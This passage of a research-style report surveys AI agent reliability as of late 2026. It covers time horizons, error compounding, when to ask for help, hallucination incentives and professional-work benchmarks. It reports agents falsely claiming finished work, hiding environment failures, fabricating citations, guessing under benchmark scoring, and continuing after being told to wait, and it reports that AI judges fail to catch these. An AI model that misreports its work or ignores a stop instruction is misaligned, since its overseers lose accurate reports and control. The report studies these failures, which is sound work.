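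Repeated runs can reveal more than the curve. If the hazard is constant within each task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, a model is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a half-hour task as in one run at a one-hour task. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, cited by Zhao, found it shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this means the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the reverse of Ord's second view.

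Even this assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task, and METR's data can't show whether they are. Long tasks may be harder from the start.

### Horizons in November 2026

For most of 2026, agents improved faster than METR could build long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214. The new suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

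*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). That doubling time is far shorter than the seven months METR first estimated for 2019 to 2025, but it falls between its January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new test suite has much longer tasks and includes some that need judgement, which models handle less well. Faisal notes that most of the suite's human completion times are still estimates.

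If an agent's 50% horizon is a working week, a constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at about 13 hours and its 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. A curve as flat as GPT-5's would put the 80% horizon at about 7 hours and the 99% horizon at about 9 minutes. An agent that can do a week's work half the time may therefore still be less reliable on ten-minute tasks than a company would want unattended software to be.

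The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time, for example, doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR's stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

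Nguyen and Fithian question what a horizon means. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. On this curve, difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is also evidence against simple compounding. If the chance of failure were the same for each minute of task length, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones.

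The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again on tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the 228-task suite. The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide outside software. It predicts success only weakly on video understanding and doesn't seem to predict it at all on freelance projects.

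Another proposal replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the task length at which people become more reliable than the agent. METR's human testers also failed more often on longer tasks, so it seems odd to require agents to reach a success rate that people don't. On METR's 2025 data, GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. But the comparison is very sensitive to the human data. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was so nearly parallel to the human one that its horizon by this measure was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would have been 36 minutes. METR has said that its testers had weak incentives, so for now this measure depends more on how hard the testers tried than on the agents. A fixed threshold is also better for a company that needs to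 know how often an agent will fail.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that length is only part of the problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave their agents to estimate 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports the estimates as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Yet OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, that rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Success therefore falls quite slowly with length, and many short tasks fail for other reasons. Some may have been impossible or badly described. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

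### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The fitted curves use only the final result of each run. To see what happens during a run, Sinha and colleagues built a task in which they could check every step. They gave a model a dictionary that matched words with numbers. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in carrying out a known procedure.

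Most of the models got the first step right every time. But within about 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models in this part of the experiment, had the correct total less than half the time. If *p* had stayed at its first-step value, the formula *p*ⁿ would have given perfect scores throughout, so *p* must have fallen.

A model's accuracy may fall during a long task because its input grows or because that input contains its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, one experiment gave the model artificial histories of a running total, with a chosen share of its earlier answers wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This second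 effect is called self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, and a transcript full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another one.

Making the models bigger didn't remove self-conditioning, but letting them reason before each answer did. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors the history contained. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. Since the leading agents of December 2026 all use reasoning, the strongest form of self-conditioning may mostly be a problem of older models. But the addition task is much simpler than real work, where an early mistake can be a wrong belief about a customer or a bad design for a program, and the reasoning starts from that mistake.

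Self-conditioning matters for agents that could otherwise recover from their mistakes. It makes an agent less accurate after a mistake, when the agent most needs to be accurate to notice and repair it. If every error is fatal, as in the compounding argument, self-conditioning makes no difference because the run has already failed before any later errors occur.

In more recent experiments, Zhao found a different reason for *p* to fall. Zhao gave two open reasoning models a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps, then compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on these steps in the longer version, even though they hadn't reached the later steps yet. The biggest factor seems to have been the longer lists of data in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for the first model. Zhao points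 to similar results by Li and colleagues, who found that models became less accurate on small, independent tasks when they had to do several together. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has an implicit budget for reasoning and spreads it more thinly when it has more tasks.

Zhao inferred a rising risk from METR's repeated runs, but these experiments undermine the assumption behind that inference. At least on these artificial problems, a long task is harder from its first step.

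### When the argument holds

Compounding describes a job well when it has many similar steps, a single error ruins the result, and nobody checks the work until the end. It also describes rare disasters well, because good work on the rest of the task can't make up for them. If an agent handles 10,000 emails and has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking confidential information in each, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

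When a mistake in one task doesn't affect the others, errors only add up. An agent that issues 1,000 separate refunds with 99.9% accuracy has just a 37% chance of a perfect record, but on average it makes one mistake, and the other 999 customers get the right amount. For this sort of work, the shop should judge the agent by the number of errors and the cost of each, because the chance of a perfect record, *p*ⁿ, makes the agent look much worse than it is.

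LeCun's stronger conclusion, that long outputs from these models must fail, hasn't held up. The formula sets no lower limit on the error rate. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes, which with a constant hazard means a 16% chance of failure per minute of human work. A horizon of a working week means about 0.03% per minute. The comparison is rough because the hazard isn't constant and METR changed its tasks in between, but the error rate has fallen by a factor of several hundred without the redesign that LeCun called for.

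Developers can also make long tasks more reliable by checking the agent's work more often. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy per step stops after every ten steps for a perfect check, and can redo a failed block once. Each block then succeeds 99.1% of the time, and all ten blocks of a 100-step task succeed 91% of the time, compared with 37% without checks. This only works if the check detects the failure and the agent can still undo what it did.

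## Can an agent tell when it should stop and ask?

If an agent can't undo an action, checking the result afterwards is too late to prevent a mistake. The agent has to be right or ask somebody first. But a person has to stop and read each question, so an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work.

### When asking is worth it

Suppose success is worth *B*, a wrong action costs *L*, and asking costs *c* and always leads to the right outcome. If the agent has a chance *p* of acting correctly, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking is worth *B* − *c*. The agent should act only when

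(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) < *c*

The left side is the average loss from acting without asking. The agent makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the owner then loses the benefit of success and also suffers the damage.

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old project folder. Clearing the space is worth $10, deleting the wrong folder costs $1,000, and interrupting the owner costs $1. The agent should act without asking only if its chance of a mistake is below 1/1,010, or about 0.1%. An agent that is right 99% of the time should ask, because acting loses 10 cents on average while asking gains $9. If a backup reduced the damage to $10, the agent would only need to be right more than 95% of the time to act without asking.

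If nobody is available to ask, the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero. Acting is then better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds *L*/(*B* + *L*), which is about 99.0% without the backup.

Asking does not always work. People sometimes approve requests out of habit or misread them, and some agents have carried on after being told to wait.

### What bad confidence does to the rule

An agent can only estimate *p*. Suppose three agents each face 1,000 such deletions and would get 990 right if they never asked. They differ only in the confidence they report.

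| Reported confidence | Questions asked | Wrong deletions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% every time | 0 | 10 | −$100 |
| 99% every time | 1,000 | 0 | $9,000 |
| 100% on 900 tasks, 90% on 100 tasks | 100 | 0 | $9,900 |

The overconfident agent never asks, and ten mistakes cancel out everything it earned. The agent that always reports 99% is perfectly calibrated, but it asks every time because its confidence is the same for safe and risky deletions. Only the last agent saves its owner much work. Current models are closer to the agent that always reports 99% than to the last one, since the Princeton tests showed that recent models are better calibrated but have little ability to tell their successes from their failures.

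A 99.9% threshold is also hard to check. A tester would need to see about 3,000 correct actions in a row to be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below one in 1,000.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace overconfidence to the way developers train and grade models. They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

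The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model that produced only true statements could also sort true statements from false ones, so generating is at least as hard as sorting. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus some terms that are usually small. Sorting works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result.

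Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. The second part of the argument is that some errors survive because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Under the usual scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. Developers compare and select models by these scores.

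One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which agents repair bugs in real software. An agent gets credit if its repair passes the tests, and none for asking the user a question. This scoring amounts to setting *L* to zero and *c* equal to *B* in the act-or-ask rule, which then favors acting whenever *p* is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

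In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the researchers stated in the questions how errors would count, the safeguard improved every model's score.

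The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. These penalties correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, much lower than the 99.9% in the deletion example.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures guessing. The rate comes from a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for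 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. When GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 41%. Wrong answers made up less than 59% of all its responses, because that total also includes the correct ones.

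A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model with a high rate can also make few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, for a rate of roughly 57%. It guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra when it doesn't know the answer, but that happens on few questions.

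OpenAI's models have probably improved on this measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model at the time. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The rate is only indirect evidence about agents, because it measures what a model does when it can't recall a fact, and an agent can often look the fact up. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score on an ordinary benchmark whenever the search finds nothing.

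### Are incentives the real cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that incentives explain false answers. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal state that registers whether a statement is true. In their view, rewards for abstaining could teach a model to output "I don't know" in certain contexts, but not to recognize when it doesn't know. They conclude that only an outside checker can prevent false answers. Their own checker compares claims with a structured database, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

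Their description of the mechanism may be right, but their conclusion is too strong. A learned pattern of saying "I don't know" is useful if it appears mostly where the model would have been wrong. The gap between 4% and 59% among leading models also suggests that developers have a lot of control over how often their models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. For example, a system that used only a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it could help with few tasks.

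It is harder to show that grading caused the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine at successive stages of their training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% after further training. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the base models.

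One would expect this if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Training models to follow instructions could also explain the results, since such models will supply citations when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven". A proper test would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

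Other causes probably contribute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on human ratings as a separate source, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The mathematical claim that guessing is the best strategy under all-or-nothing grading is better supported than the causal claim that such grading makes models guess.

### When the instruction is unclear

An agent can have every fact it needs and still not know what the user wants. Kalai and colleagues leave this problem out of their theory. They give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines.

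To study whether an agent can tell when to ask, researchers remove information from a complete instruction. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes deleting details such as "black" or "leather" from half the tasks in a simulated shop, leaving only the type of product and the price limit. If the agent asks, it receives the full instruction and can still succeed. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares the same agent on complete and incomplete versions of a task. It counts only explicit requests to the user for information or permission, so an agent gets no credit for checking its own work.

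A test of whether an agent knows when to ask must also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asked would catch every vague instruction. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalizes agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. *CLEAT* (2026) measures both kinds of error for an agent specially trained to ask. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and clear ones it made the right choice 83.95% of the time. Those were the best results of the methods compared, but the agent still went ahead without asking on about one vague instruction in seven. Some other methods asked about vague instructions at a similar rate but made the right choice noticeably less often overall, so they must have asked more unnecessary questions about clear ones.

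*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that, in their setting, an agent has to keep asking at a steady rate or risk a catastrophe. So it looks risky for an owner to count on an agent asking a lot in its first weeks and then needing to ask less and less.

### Reporting work as done

If an agent should have asked and didn't, its final report is the owner's next chance to find out. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report of completion as false when the agent did not complete the task but its report leads the user to believe it did. Under this definition, an agent that fails and says so has reported honestly.

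Agents often give false reports of their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes review tasks in which agents had to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In the overclaiming runs, agents were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

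Agents also conceal faults in their environment. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on 200 tasks in environments the researchers had deliberately disrupted. All 11 did this, for example by hiding failures or claiming operations they hadn't performed. The researchers call this deception, but a false report doesn't show that a model was trying to mislead anyone.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether a second model could detect an agent's false claims of success by reading the record of its run. The tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps where the database shows whether the agent did the job. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false successes, in which the agent reported finishing a task it hadn't finished. The best AI judge scored 0.54 at separating these from real successes, where 0.5 is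 guessing. Agents had often declared a task complete after reading data without changing anything, and the judges tended to mistake a long, complicated series of actions for success. A detector that used only the sequence of the agent's calls to the apps scored 0.95 on unfamiliar tasks. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents declared completion after very little exploration.

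*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that models used as graders often accept fluent errors as correct. If developers use such a grader to reward an agent during training, a convincing false report may receive as much reward as finished work.

Agents can also report less progress than they have made. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that some agents named a stage the task had already passed, while others were accurate mid-task but reported finished work as unfinished. An owner who trusts such a report may tell the agent to do the job again, and if the job was a payment, it could be made twice.

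### A guarantee for asking

Conformal prediction can help decide when an agent should ask, even if the agent's confidence is inaccurate. This statistical method gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in everyday language. For example, the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

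KnowNo works like this for a single decision:

1. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the right action in each.
2. For each scenario, a language model drafts four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The researchers choose a success target, such as 85%, and find a cutoff that the right option's probability reaches in at least 341 of the 400 scenarios.
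4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The guarantee comes from ranking the right options by the probability the model gave them. If the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the 400 examples, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, so the chance that it falls in the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly more cautious so that they can be 99% sure the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest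 probability the model gave to a right action at any step.

KnowNo still meets its guaranteed success rate when the model's probabilities are poor, but it asks for help more often. On kitchen tasks with an 85% target, it chose the right action 87% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 model and asked for help in 67% of trials. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, it also reached 87% but asked for help in 86% of trials. Without help, PaLM 2 chose correctly only 62% of the time.

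The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. The real kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, although it had the right plan for 87%. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person answers correctly.

An 85% target is far below the 99.9% in the deletion example. With 400 examples, a 99.9% target would force the robot to keep every option and ask every time. The basic method needs at least 999 examples before it can rule out any option. Even then, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios and counts a spilled drink the same as a kitchen fire, so a robot could meet its target while being almost perfect with cups and often wrong with metal bowls.

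The assumption most likely to fail is that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. A robot might be calibrated in a home where 90% of instructions are familiar and 10% are unusual. If the right action reaches the cutoff for 90% of the familiar instructions and 40% of the unusual ones, it does so for the guaranteed 85% overall. If the robot then moves to a home where half the instructions are unusual, the right action reaches the same cutoff only 65% of the time, and the method does not detect the change.

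Software agents face such changes constantly, as websites and customers' requests shift. An attacker can also write a message designed to raise a harmful action's probability above the cutoff. A new version of the model changes the probabilities too, so the old cutoff no longer applies. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, so recalibrating is practical after a planned update, but not after a change nobody noticed.

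## How well do agents do real paid work?

Agents still fail at most complete jobs that a client would pay for, although they are improving fast. Several tests now measure this directly by giving an agent what a freelancer or new employee would receive and comparing the result with what a professional would deliver. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how well agents do this work. Designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark.

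### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety with Scale Labs, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. Each project has a client's brief, the client's files and the work a paid professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

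The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The index has 240 projects, so the best result rose from 6 acceptable projects to 38 in less than a year. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher.

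Some of the rise comes from better scaffolds. In the July tests, each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, the critic, opened the files, checked them against the brief and asked for revisions until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The usual limit was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because its tokens cost more. Both the model and the setup changed between rounds, so the sixfold rise doesn't show how much the models alone improved. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of that, since both ran in the same scaffold.

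Failed work can look good at first, even when it comes from the best agent. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs looked unprofessional. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's projects as examples and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

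The standard for the automation rate is one professional's finished work. A second professional with the same brief would probably fall short of it on some projects, so the human level is probably a little under 100%, though presumably far above 15.8%.

Agents did as well or slightly better on projects that took the professionals longer, so METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, fit the results poorly. Agents couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. METR (2026) mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, where a job's price doesn't correlate with a model's success rate. A company therefore can't assume that small or cheap jobs are safer to delegate to agents.

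### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier models until it accepted about 3% of their projects, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators accepted. They then tried it on two newer models.

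| Model | Human acceptance | Judge's acceptance | Judge's acceptances that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people accepted, most of its acceptances would still have been mistakes. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them, but a client who relied on it would pay for a lot of bad work.

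The Center for AI Safety attributes the problem to the difficulty of judging the work. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and agents are still weak at using 3D software. Tuning the judge on older models may have added to the error, because a threshold that rejects their crude work can let through work with subtler faults. If so, a judge tuned on today's models would probably fail on the next ones too.

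The AI critic improved the agents' work even though the AI judge was unreliable. A critic helps whenever it finds one real fault that the agent can fix, while a judge has to rule out every serious fault. Automated judges should improve as models get better at using software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra needed about half as much time per task.

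### Work inside one organization

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand over parts of the job to AI (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026). The AI failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

By October Epoch had expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

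Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They had more trouble when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

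GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to check the experiment's settings as well as its results, which takes much longer than reading the report.

Fable 5.1 met the standard on one task, making basic charts. It usually made an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score, so Epoch's figures somewhat understate how much of its work the models can do.

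In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard for employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both can be true, since a model may produce some kinds of professional documents and still fail at Epoch's research. Eleven tasks from one employer are also a small sample. But buyers would be unwise to assume that the advertised standard matches theirs without trying the model on their own work.

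### Tests across many professions

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) covers far more occupations, with more than 1,500 tasks that Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley, collected from experts in 55 professions that don't involve physical work. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5 failed every task in the hardest tier soon after its release in June. The same model ranked first on Agent Arena, which compares agents on long jobs such as web research and building applications. A ranking only compares agents with each other, so the top agent may still not be good enough to employ.

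In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models scored below 25% in a Berkeley study of more than 50 industries. The study apparently used the same exam. OpenAI released its GPT-6 models after both reports, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Scores on GDPx, a newer test, rose quickly in its first month. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched the test on November 1 with 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the first day, at 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

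These low scores have causes besides weak ability. The law and finance tasks give no partial credit by default. In cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, safety filters can stop a model from attempting a task, and GPT-6.2 Astra itself refuses some tasks that earlier filters blocked. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit. They consider both rankings defensible. A refusal makes the model less useful to customers with legitimate work, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't do the work.

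An agent's score can depend heavily on what the test counts as success. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers more than 600 office tasks in small simulated companies. It scores only the data an agent leaves behind, such as customer records and spreadsheets, not its reply, so it can't measure the quality of advice. The top score on personnel tasks is 43%, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tax professionals are often paid for advice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A homeowner who has lived in a property for two of the five years before a sale can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax. An agent correctly told Anna that either date would satisfy this rule, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so delaying the sale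 past then could be very expensive. The agent would have passed a test that checked only its answer to her question. Surge AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing such gaps, but a competent accountant would surely have mentioned the deadline.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR added judgement tasks to its evaluation in November. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

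The safest reading of the reporting on the first task is that AI-designed tests have improved a lot but are still of little practical use to METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rates the designs of newer models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using, or if the first statement covers only some of the models.

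METR found similar weaknesses in earlier evaluations. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's previous tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) also went beyond software by including a set of conceptual arguments in its tests of Opus 5.5.

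Research is especially demanding because nobody can give the agent the right answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version of the test used only one paper, so a different paper could have given a very different figure.

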